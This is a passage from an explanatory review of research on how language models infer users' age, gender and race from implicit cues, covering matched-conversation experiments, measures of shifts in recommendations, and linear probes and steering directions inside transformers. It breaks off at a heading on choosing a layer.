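# Locating and steering demographic-sensitive behaviour inside language models

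## Demographic inference and the parts of a transformer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to people who ask the same question, partly because of signs of who is asking. A name, a hobby or a turn of phrase can suggest a user's age, gender, race or social class. Anything in the input that does this is a demographic cue. The cue is explicit when the user states the attribute and implicit when the text is only associated with it.

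Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, produced the effect by adding a one-line note to the system prompt (the instructions a user does not see) naming a sport the user does. The note imitated the memory feature of commercial chatbots, which keeps facts about a user between conversations. The user then asked which of two jobs would suit them, requesting only the job's name in reply. The researchers tested 200 pairs of jobs five times each, with one male-stereotyped and one female-stereotyped occupation in every pair. Neither the note nor the question mentioned gender. When the note named a male-associated sport, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases. The paper gives 62.5% for female-associated sports, but its text defines that number as the share of male-stereotyped jobs, while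 its figure caption defines it as the share of jobs that fit the stereotype, which would put male-stereotyped jobs at about 37.5%. The share of male-stereotyped jobs was therefore lower for female-associated sports by about 20 points under the text's definition, or 45 under the caption's.

A person who once mentioned softball practice is unlikely to have meant it to be used in career advice. But when users stated their gender in the question ("as a man"), GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

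Implicit personalization is a change in a model's answer caused by cues to an attribute the user never stated. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses the term for the model's inference of the attribute, while *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) uses it for the tailored output. The cues in the second paper include a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. Defining the term by the output is the safer starting point, because anyone can observe a changed answer, while showing that the model inferred an attribute requires separate evidence.

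Such changes can be welcome. A child, for example, may be better off with films suited to children. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, emphasize what the user meant to convey. A student who asks about universities and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" has invited the model to take race into account, whereas a student who mentions volunteering with a group that serves Black communities has not, and may not be Black.

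### Encoding, use and verbalisation

A model *encodes* an attribute when its internal state differs systematically between, for example, female and male users. It *uses* the attribute when that difference changes the answer, and *verbalises* it when the output names it. Each claim needs its own test, though people often conflate them. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested encoding by training classifiers to predict the user's group from the model's internal state. They also made requests where the user's background is relevant, such as for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and separately asked the model directly, "What is my race?"

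A model can encode an attribute without using it. To continue a text, a model has to keep track of its content, so a conversation about softball leaves traces of softball in the internal state. Anything that correlates with softball can then be partly recovered from those traces, whether or not the model's answer depends on it. Yan and colleagues raise this objection to studies that only show that an attribute can be read out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their history of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers must consider carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network.

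An answer can also change without the model ever representing the user's race or gender. Kwanzaa and certain films appear near each other in ordinary writing, so a mention of Kwanzaa could lead a model to those films by topic alone. Yan and colleagues therefore trace a chain from cue to internal state to answer, without claiming that the model first infers an identity.

Verbalisation is the weakest guide to the other two. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside a model partly because language models do not reliably explain their own outputs. Omissions are also poor evidence. In the sports experiment, the system prompt told the model not to disclose the stored facts, so a reply that left out the user's gender would not show whether the model had encoded it. Text can also mislead when a second network translates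 a model's internal state into words, as in *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), because those words are an interpretation of the encoding and not something the model under study told the user.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, adds another property, whether the distances between groups inside a model match the distances between those groups' real answers to opinion surveys. A model could encode every group distinctly and still place them at the wrong distances from each other.

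### The user and the person in the text

Chen and colleagues call a model's internal representation of the person it is talking to the *user model*. Many studies of bias concern someone other than the user, such as a patient in a case description or an applicant whose CV the model screens. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish fairness toward the user ("first-person") from fairness toward people whom a system ranks or assesses ("third-person"). In their example of an overlap, Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily. The conversation then contains the user's name and another person's, each with its own demographic associations.

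The same words can describe the user or someone the user mentions, so the two cases are easy to confuse inside a model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore wrote training prompts in which the user is poor and a neighbour is rich. In one of their test prompts, a pregnant user describes a poor Black man who gave up his seat at a bus stop. A classifier that responded to "poor", "Black" and "man" wherever they appeared would misclassify this user. In other experiments, such as Robbani's, the model simulates a survey respondent, and the demographic description belongs to the person whose answers it has to predict. Showing that a result about one of these roles holds for another requires a separate test.

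### How a prompt moves through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B, a small model that several of these studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position. A 500-token prompt gives Mistral-7B 16,500 residual-stream activations, counting the starting vector at each position and the state after each of the 32 layers.

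A layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write FFN, "feed-forward network"). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update in two lines, here in plain notation and without the normalisation steps that rescale the vector:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each block adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the activation at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this property formally. Information from an early layer therefore stays available to later layers unless another block cancels it.

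Attention moves information between positions. The attention block consists of several *heads*, 32 per layer in Mistral-7B, and each head does the same kind of calculation. For position i it computes a weight w_ij for position i itself and for every earlier position j, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the stream at i the sum

Σ w_ij · (x_j W), over all j ≤ i

where W is a matrix of numbers fixed in training. The weights settle where the head takes information from, and W settles what it passes on. Later positions are out of reach. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same operation as reading from the residual streams of previous positions and writing to the current one. The MLP block, by contrast, works on each position separately. A cue at the start of a conversation can therefore affect a later position only through attention.

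In the note about the user's sport, the positions that hold the word "softball" gain the model's learned associations with it in the early layers. Attention heads at later positions, in the question about jobs, can copy some of this information forward. The model computes its probabilities for the first word of the answer from the final activation at the last token position, so anything that influences that word must reach this position by the final layer. This is why many studies record activations there. Yan and colleagues choose the last token because it already integrates every preceding turn. Using the last token also makes it easier to compare prompts of different lengths, which do not line up word for word.

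The last position "integrates" information from the prompt but may not contain all of it. Attention heads bring forward what training made useful for predicting the next token, and the rest may stay at earlier positions. When the answer is longer than one token, each new token becomes the last position in turn, and the heads there can draw on "softball" directly. A measurement at the end of the prompt can therefore miss influence that enters later.

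### A concept as a direction

Much of the work relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. A direction is a vector of length one along which an attribute appears to vary.

Let the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose one conversation produces the activation a = (4, 2). Its component along d is the dot product:

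a · d = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0

The projection of a onto d is that number times d, or (2.4, 3.2). Subtracting the projection from a leaves (1.6, −1.2), which is perpendicular to d and is the part of a that d does not capture. If a second conversation produces b = (1, −2), its component along d is −1.0 and its remainder is again (1.6, −1.2), so the two activations differ only along d. If the first user is a woman and the second a man, d is a perfect gender direction for this tiny dataset.

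The main methods measure or change this one number. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from activations, computes a component like a · d and converts it into a probability. Steering adds a multiple of d during generation. For example, adding 2d to a raises its component from 4 to 6 and leaves the remainder unchanged. Ablation subtracts the projection, which sets the component to zero and gives both conversations the same activation, (1.6, −1.2). This does not place a user halfway between the groups, because the midpoint between the two users is a component of 1.5.

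Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as nearly orthogonal directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, changing one feature can also change another. If a gender direction and an occupation direction have a dot product of 0.2, moving an activation five units along the first shifts its component along the second by one unit. A single direction also suits a contrast between two groups, but four racial categories will generally need more than one. And the direction that best separates two groups of recorded activations may not be one that the model's later computation depends on.

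### What localisation can mean

Researchers say they have "localised" an attribute when they have found any of several different things.

| What they locate | The claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The attribute is readable, or affects the output, at this depth | Which earlier layer supplied it |
| Token position | The information is present at this point in the prompt | Which heads brought it there |
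| Component | This head, MLP block or neuron contributes it | Whether it survives in the sum that later layers receive |
| Direction | The attribute varies along this vector | Whether the answer depends on that vector |
| Feature | One learned unit with a human-written label stands for the attribute | Whether the label fits, and whose attribute it is |

The features in the last row usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent an activation with a small number of active units. People or other models then interpret these units.

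The additive structure of the residual stream explains much of the right-hand column. An attribute that enters the stream at layer 5 may be just as readable at layer 20, though layer 20 had no part in producing it. Robbani argues that because the stream sums the output of every head and MLP block, it can also dilute a signal that is clear in a few heads, so a weak reading from the stream does not show that the model lacks the information. Robbani's search of Mistral-7B covers 1,089 locations, all at a single token position: 1,024 heads, 33 points along the residual stream and 32 MLP outputs.

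Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how far the output shifts toward that of the first run. This can show that a layer matters. But when the whole activation is copied, patching can't identify which direction within the layer is responsible, because it transfers every direction at once, including information about the conversation's topic along with any trace of gender.

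The behaviour researchers choose to explain also limits what they locate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for neurons behind a model's inferences about its user. In its dataset, the user shares a fact about themselves and asks for an invented Wikipedia infobox, whose fields make the model write down a gender, religion or country of origin. Neurons found this way help explain how the model states an attribute. Testing whether the same neurons bias a job recommendation that never mentions gender takes a separate experiment.

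### Why the methods need the weights

Every method described above requires recording or changing activations while the model runs. Researchers can do this only if they have the weights, the trained numbers that define the model, on a machine they control. A commercial chat service gives them only text. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for working with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a freely available model from Meta. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recorded activations in four models with public weights but could test GPT-5 only through its text output. Their GPT-5 result shows that a stored sport shifts the recommendation, but not which layer or direction inside the model is responsible.

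Small models are also more practical to study because they need less computing power. Yan and colleagues ran all their experiments, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, in about 75 hours of computing time and without training any model. Most of the published evidence on demographic attributes comes from open-weight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Only the developers of larger closed models can apply the same methods to those models' weights, and findings from the small models do not establish where, or whether, the same structure exists in the large ones.

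## Building matched conversations and measuring the change in behaviour

Before looking for a demographic cue's effect inside a model, researchers have to show that the cue changes the model's answers. Activation patching, for example, needs two outputs that differ, because otherwise there is nothing to measure.

The usual test is a matched pair, two conversations that are alike except that only one contains the cue. If the model answers them differently, the cue is the likely cause. Such pairs are hard to build in practice. For example, replacing bread with miso soup changes the topic as well as the association with a group, and language models also react to rewording that doesn't change the meaning.

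Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, measured this sensitivity to wording. They gave three models a list of 25 films or songs that a person had liked and asked for recommendations. One version of the prompt added a sentence such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Three others only reworded the request. They then compared the recommendations from each version with those from the original prompt, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Differences near the top of the lists count more.

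Rewording alone produced average distances of 0.45 to 0.61, depending on the model and dataset. The sentence about gender, age or both produced 0.52 to 0.64. For film recommendations from GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 0.495 for rewording and 0.571 for the identity sentence. Without the reworded versions, a researcher would have attributed the whole 0.571 to demographics.

A distance also does not show which way the list changed. Gan and Dong therefore used records of what people had watched or played to calculate how much more popular each title was within the user's group than among all users. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the identity sentence moved the list toward titles that were more popular in the group. This shift is better evidence of a demographic effect than the distance, and measuring it does not require researchers to choose a list of stereotypes.

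### Templates, role-play and real conversations

Templates give the tightest control. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) wrote user turns with a gap, such as "I am really into {}", and filled it with either a neutral item or one that earlier research associates with a demographic group. Neutral items included bread, water and watching movies. Miso soup was associated with Asian users, beer with men and going to the mall with adolescents. Each conversation opened with an introduction that either stated the user's attribute or left it out, followed by six rounds of requests. In some conversations, a user who had stated one gender discussed interests associated with another. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from 404 items.

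Even here the cue carries more than a demographic association, because beer and water differ in other ways. The method also covers only the stereotypes that researchers think to include. Neplenbroek and colleagues found no suitable stereotypes for non-binary users, and most of their items reflect American culture.

Chen and colleagues instead had a language model write whole conversations in the role of a user with a given attribute. The text can be more varied, but the generating model determines how a poor or older user talks. Neplenbroek and colleagues object that the attribute enters the conversation mostly through the generating model's stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate their effect. A model that does well on such data may only have recognised those stereotypes.

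Researchers can avoid caricature by using real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections in which participants reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States. The demographic cues are whatever these people happened to write. But groups also differ in topic and writing style, and researchers can't rerun a conversation with the same person and a different gender. The conversations are also not fully natural, because the participants were hired and about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations began with a prompt that the organisers supplied.

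A compromise is to rewrite real prompts in matched versions. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each: one using features that linguists report as more common among women, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I", and one with those features removed. By majority vote, human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites still asked for the same thing as the original. They rated the rewrites somewhat less realistic than real prompts, at 3.84 against 4.37 on a five-point scale.

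These checks take little effort and are worth running whenever a model writes test data, but they do not catch everything. In the paper's example, one prompt begins "Compose an email" and the other "Let's compose an email together". The model answers the second by offering help before it gives the draft. The offer makes the response less formal, but it is also a reasonable reply to someone who proposes working together.

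### Yan and colleagues' dataset

Yan and colleagues combined a fixed structure with text written by GPT-4o. They made 50 scenarios, each a conversation with five user turns, and several versions of each:

- In the cued version, every user turn contains one cue, drawn at random from a pool of cultural references, foods, hobbies, descriptions of behaviour and similar material. The text never names the attribute.
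- In the neutral version, fillers without a demographic association take the place of the cues.
- The explicit version states the attribute, as a reference point for how far the model moves when it is told.

The topic of each assistant turn stays the same across versions, and every conversation ends with the same request for five films, by title and year only. There are nine cued conditions: three for race (Black, Asian, White), two for gender (male, female) and four for age (child, adolescent, adult, older adult). This gives 450 cued–neutral pairs for each of the five models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4). The models always produce their most probable next token, so random sampling cannot cause a difference between two answers.

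The neutral version is important because comparing a cued conversation with a bare request for films would mix the effect of the cue with the effect of having any conversation at all. But it can't remove the effect of the cue's subject matter. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just be continuing a topic, as in the Kwanzaa example. Five cues in five turns is also a lot compared with most real conversations. Other researchers cannot regenerate the same dialogues because Yan and colleagues are withholding the templates behind the cues.

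### Measuring how far the answer moved, and where

For their first measure, semantic distance, Yan and colleagues looked up plot summaries of the five recommended films and joined them into one text. A sentence-embedding model, which converts text into a vector so that similar texts get similar vectors, then processed the text. If u is the vector for the cued list and v the vector for the neutral list, the distance is

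1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The result is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as the plots become less alike. Replacing one heist film with another changes it little, while replacing a heist film with a family drama changes it more. But it would register that second change whether or not family dramas had anything to do with the user's group.

The second measure, the content alignment ratio, is the share of the five films that are associated with the cued group. GPT-4o gives each film one label, following written definitions that include example titles. Here is an invented pair of lists for a conversation with Black-associated cues:

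| Cued list | Label | Neutral list | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Panther* | Black | *Get Out* | Black |
| *Moonlight* | Black | *Inception* | neutral |
| *Get Out* | Black | *Toy Story* | neutral |
| *Inception* | neutral | *The Martian* | neutral |
| *Paddington 2* | neutral | *Paddington 2* | neutral |

The cued list scores 3/5 = 0.6 and the neutral list 1/5 = 0.2, so the shift is 0.4. Subtracting the neutral score accounts for *Get Out*, which the model recommended without any cue. With only five films, a single title changes the score by 0.2, so one pair of lists is weak evidence and researchers need to average over many scenarios.

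GPT-4o both wrote the conversations and labelled the films, so the labels could reflect its own associations. To check, one author relabelled 90 films, 30 per attribute, without seeing the original labels. The two sets agreed on 93% of films for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age. All eleven disagreements about age concerned whether a film was "adult" or neutral, which casts much more doubt on the adult condition than on the child condition. Because the author used the same definitions as GPT-4o, the check shows that they are usable, at least for race and gender, but not that they are good. A different list of example films could also give different scores.

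### Which cues changed the recommendations

Black-associated and child-associated cues shifted the recommendations of all five models, while White-associated cues shifted none. The effects of the other cues varied by model. Adult cues, for instance, had a significant effect only on the two largest models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 each shifted in seven of the nine conditions, Mistral-7B in six and Qwen3-8B in four.

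The criterion for these counts was somewhat lenient. A condition counted if either of two measures passed a significance test at the 5% level, with no correction for the number of tests. If no cue had any effect, this criterion would produce up to 4.5 positives on average among the 45 combinations of model and condition. Yan and colleagues found 31, so chance cannot explain most of them, but a few of the isolated ones may be false.

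The result for White cues has at least two possible explanations. A model may already treat an unmarked user as White, so White-associated cues add nothing. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found signs of this when they asked models to guess the race of users who had given no cue. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B answered "White" for nearly all of them, although GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". Alternatively, the measure may miss the effect, because Yan and colleagues' definition of White-associated films covers Westerns, country-music biopics and European historical dramas, which a model may rarely recommend to anyone.

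Real users give several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also tested four-turn conversations with two cues for each of two attributes. They compared these with conversations that had two cues for one attribute and neutral fillers for the rest. The semantic shift from mixed cues was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. This may be partly because a list of five films has limited room for both kinds of content. They found little consistent evidence that one attribute changed the effect of another, with 12 of 405 comparisons remaining significant after correction for multiple testing.

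Films make an effect easier to find because many have an obvious cultural association. The tests with books and articles used only Llama-3-8B. Black and child cues still produced measurable shifts in those tests, but no one has shown that the same pattern holds for the other four models.

### How the question affects the result

In the 2025 template study, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models directly for the user's race, age, gender or class after a conversation full of stereotyped interests. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, but the conversations did affect their answers to indirect requests. After a conversation with Asian-associated content, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a story about the user's "culture" that included Korean street food and K-pop. Even when users had stated their gender, interests associated with another gender raised Gemma-2-9B's mentions of that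 other gender by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points in answers to indirect questions.

GPT-5's career advice shows a similar gap. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment, the model declined almost every question from users who stated their gender, yet the sport mentioned in a stored note changed which jobs it chose. A test that used only stated gender would have produced almost only refusals, and researchers could easily have concluded that gender did not influence the advice.

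The two conditions are not a matched pair, however. The example of the explicit question is "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?", whereas the question that accompanied the sport also told the model to reply with only the suitable job. This instruction may itself have discouraged refusals. The experiment also had no version without a sport, so we can't tell whether male-associated sports, female-associated sports or both changed the answers. The comparison between the two groups of sports is sounder because the question was the same for both.

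Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an open question: which sport the user should take up. They stored only the user's first name. The model suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. They used five names per gender with 50 repetitions each. The repetitions make the result more precise for those ten names but do not show that other names would have the same effect.

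### Different cues for the same group

Researchers often use one type of cue, such as names, and describe the result as the effect of race or gender. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether this is justified. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. "Probing" here means prompting a model with cues, not training a classifier on its activations. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure.

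Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-5.2, asking for medical, legal and salary advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race in four ways: a first name, an earlier conversation by a real person, an explicit label, or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. For every question, they calculated how much each cue changed the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these changes between cues.

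Different lists of Black-associated names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, about 0.7 between earlier conversations and other cues, and only 0.49 between dialect and other cues. The type of cue mattered more than the group it suggested. Changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while changes for the same group correlated at 0.66 when the types differed. So most of the change from the no-cue answer comes from adding a name or an earlier conversation, regardless of which group it suggests. Comparing groups with the same type of cue is therefore a better way to look for a race direction.

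The choice of cue can reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, outcomes for Black users were higher than those for White users with one cue and lower with another, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two cues did not overlap. A study with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference in 32.4% of cases, and about the direction of the gender difference in 22.6%. The majority is not necessarily right, but these rates are a reasonable measure of how much the result depends on the cue.

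In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six types of cue on seven models and found that the answers correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between types. These correlations are higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found, but they don't necessarily show more agreement, because they compare the answers themselves rather than the changes in the answers. A model recommends a higher salary to a surgeon than to a cashier whatever the cue, and this alone produces a high correlation, even if one cue raises salaries and another lowers them.

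The cues also gave different results when Weeber and colleagues compared groups. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, stating the attribute in the user's message produced significant group differences in 20, earlier conversations by real people did so in nine, and a name in the system prompt did so in one. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a stated attribute as a request to take it into account. If so, studies that rely on explicit statements will overestimate how much models adapt to people who never mention their group.

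Part of the disagreement arises because a cue also changes other features of the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues found that the prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. OLMo-2-7B never guessed that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet it had the largest dialect differences of the three models. This shows that a dialect effect is not enough to establish that a model represents race internally, though OLMo-2-7B may still do so, since a model's stated guesses are weak evidence of what it encodes.

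Van Koevering and Field similarly found that prompts with women-associated phrasing tended to get responses in simpler and less formal language, especially for emails and job applications, while adding "Sign off as" with a male or female name had virtually no effect. Testing only names would therefore have given a researcher nothing to localise. The effect of phrasing was clear, but a researcher who tested only phrasing could not be sure that it concerned gender.

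### Small group differences in real conversations

Matched pairs with strong cues show what a model can do, but not how much difference demographics make in ordinary use. To measure this, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) added questions about salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the real conversations in PRISM and Community Alignment. They used 50 questions per domain and tested three models of 8 to 27 billion parameters.

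Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. For salary, the significant differences between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. These figures leave out the non-significant comparisons and use only the groups furthest apart, so a typical gap would be smaller. In the other domains, the groups furthest apart received different answers to fewer than 1.5 of the 50 questions on average, and to 2.5 at most. Individual conversations, however, could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

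The authors then tried to predict the answers from the users' demographics and from features of the conversation, including topic, emotion, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while conversations about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. The models also had difficulty inferring most demographics from these conversations, so such inferences are less likely to drive the differences.

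A direct comparison for Gemma-3-12B, using PRISM, separates the two influences. The numbers are average differences in recommended salary between two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds $173 to $184. A change of group adds $3 to $14.

This is compatible with Yan and colleagues' results, because they filled each conversation with cues chosen for their associations and then asked for films, whereas most real conversations contain weaker cues that have little to do with a salary question. It does mean that a strong effect in matched pairs may be rare or small in practice.

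Conversation topics also differ between groups. Younger PRISM users talked more about job hunting, a topic associated with lower salary recommendations, and they received slightly lower recommendations. A model can therefore treat groups differently without representing age. Adding topic to the statistical model reduced the influence of demographics by a median of about 14%, so the recorded topics account for only part of the group differences.

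An activation direction that separates younger from older users in real conversations may therefore partly separate job seekers from everyone else. Comparing users who discuss the same topic reduces this problem but does not remove it, because PRISM has only 22 topic clusters, and two users from the same group and cluster still received recommendations $1,494 apart on average.

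## Training linear probes to read an inferred demographic

Once researchers know that a cue changes a model's answers, they can train a linear probe to test whether the model's activations also differ between groups of users, and at which layers. If the probe predicts the right group for conversations outside its training data, the activations contain information that separates the groups.

Much of this work builds on Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had GPT-3.5 and a Llama-2 chat model play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses, which gave them 13,900 conversations. The procedure has five steps:

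1. Give each conversation a label, such as "older adult".
2. Set some conversations aside for testing. Chen and colleagues kept 20%, with each group making up the same share of the training and test sets.
3. Run the model on every conversation and record the activation at one token position, at every layer.
4. At each layer, train a classifier to predict the labels of the training conversations.
5. Count how often it predicts the labels of the test conversations.

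Their probes correctly classified 91% to 98% of test conversations, depending on the attribute and the token position, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of the same conversations predicts the labels almost as well. The meaning of such a score depends on the choices made at each step, beginning with the label.

### Whose attribute the label records

If a woman asks a chatbot about football and car repairs and the model treats her as a man, a probe that predicts "male" matches how the model treats her but not her actual gender. Whether this counts as an error depends on which of three labels the researchers use.

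For labels, Chen and colleagues used the attribute that the experimenter assigned to the role-played user. Such labels are easy to produce, and the groups can be of any size, but they describe role-played users, not real ones. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that they removed non-binary users from the data because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers had many problems, including a confusion of non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

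The second option is the user's true attribute, which in practice means the one they report. Neplenbroek and colleagues used these labels in their study of real conversations, leaving out participants who had not disclosed the attribute or had answered "Other". These labels are right for privacy questions, such as whether someone with access to the activations could work out a user's religion. They are less suitable for explaining a model's answer, because the model can act on a wrong guess about the user.

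The third is the model's own belief. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, measured it through behaviour. They ended a real conversation with a request, such as one for an invented Wikipedia infobox about the user, and had the model generate ten answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged which gender each answer assumed, and the average of these judgments was the model's "revealed belief". To read the activations, they used a decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched users' self-reported gender in 61% of cases and the model's revealed belief in 73%. A linear probe trained on the true labels matched the revealed belief less often than the decoder did.

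Revealed beliefs are hard to measure because the request used to elicit a belief can create it. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found two requests that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, but found only heavily biased requests for other attributes and for the 70-billion-parameter model. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains on the model's own beliefs.

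The model's belief is the most relevant of the three labels for explaining implicit personalization. But this label comes from the model's answers, so a probe that predicts it well in the last layers may only be detecting the words the model is about to produce.

### Where in the prompt to record the activation

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe that differ in token position. For the *reading* probes, they added "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation, replacing "age" with the relevant attribute, and recorded the last token. For the *control* probes, they used the end of the user's message.

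| Probe | Position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | After the added sentence | Age 0.98, gender 0.94, education 0.96, socioeconomic status 0.97 |
| Control | End of the user's message | 0.91 to 0.96 across the four attributes |

The added sentence prompts the model to bring information about the user to the last position, since the natural next word is the name of a group. It also makes conversations on different topics end in the same way. But the model may infer the user's age only because the sentence mentions it. A high score would then show that the model can infer age from the conversation, but not that it does so when someone asks for a film. The control probe tests this better. It was only slightly less accurate in these data, so most of the information was present without the added sentence.

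Reading probes and control probes classify in the same way, and their names describe how they are used. Chen and colleagues showed users the reading probes' predictions on a dashboard and used the control probes to steer the model's answers.

Van Koevering and Field instead averaged the activations over all token positions, which keeps information that never reaches the last one. They trained probes to detect women-associated phrasing and the gender of the name in a sign-off. At layer 0, before any attention block has acted, every probe performed at chance. This is surprising because the average includes the vectors for "maybe" and "isn't it", so the result is worth checking. Chance performance would be expected from a probe on the last token, since each prompt usually ends with the same token. In later layers the probes could detect the gender of the name, even though the name had almost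 no effect on the responses.

### The classifier and its formula

The usual classifier is logistic regression. For an activation a, it computes a score z and turns it into a probability p:

z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training determines the vector w, which has one weight for each number in the activation, and the constant b. A score z of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and larger scores give probabilities closer to 1. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector d, which is the probe's candidate direction for the attribute. The score depends only on the activation's component along d. With more than two groups, researchers can train one classifier per group to distinguish it from all the others.

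The probability can mislead when a probe has a strong default. A blog post on the forum LessWrong, *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, describes probes of the same kind on Llama-3.2-3B. For gender, the scores were as follows:

| Message | Score z | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 2.75 | 0.94 |
| "As a dad of three" | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0 | 0.50 |

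The mother's message changed the predicted probability much more than the father's did, but left the prediction close to even between male and female. Both phrases moved the score, z, by 2.75, in opposite directions, so changes in z are a better way to compare the strength of cues, including smaller edits. Adding an emoji shifted the gender score by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. It changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

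Emojis usually come at the end of a message, close to where the probe takes its activation, which could have exaggerated their effect. But moving them to the middle kept 89% of the shift for gender and socioeconomic status.

Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels a high probability. An activation often has more numbers than there are training examples. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their 2025 probes for social class on 442 examples, while Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers limit this overfitting by adding a penalty, λ|w|², on large weights. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried four values of λ on a separate 10% of their data and chose 0.01. Robbani also reduced each activation to 128 numbers before training, keeping the directions along which activations varied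 most.

A more flexible classifier might find information that a linear one misses, but it could also do more of the inference itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried a small neural network as a probe on OLMo2-1B, the model where their linear probes did worst, and found no significant improvement.

### Choosing a layer and holding out data

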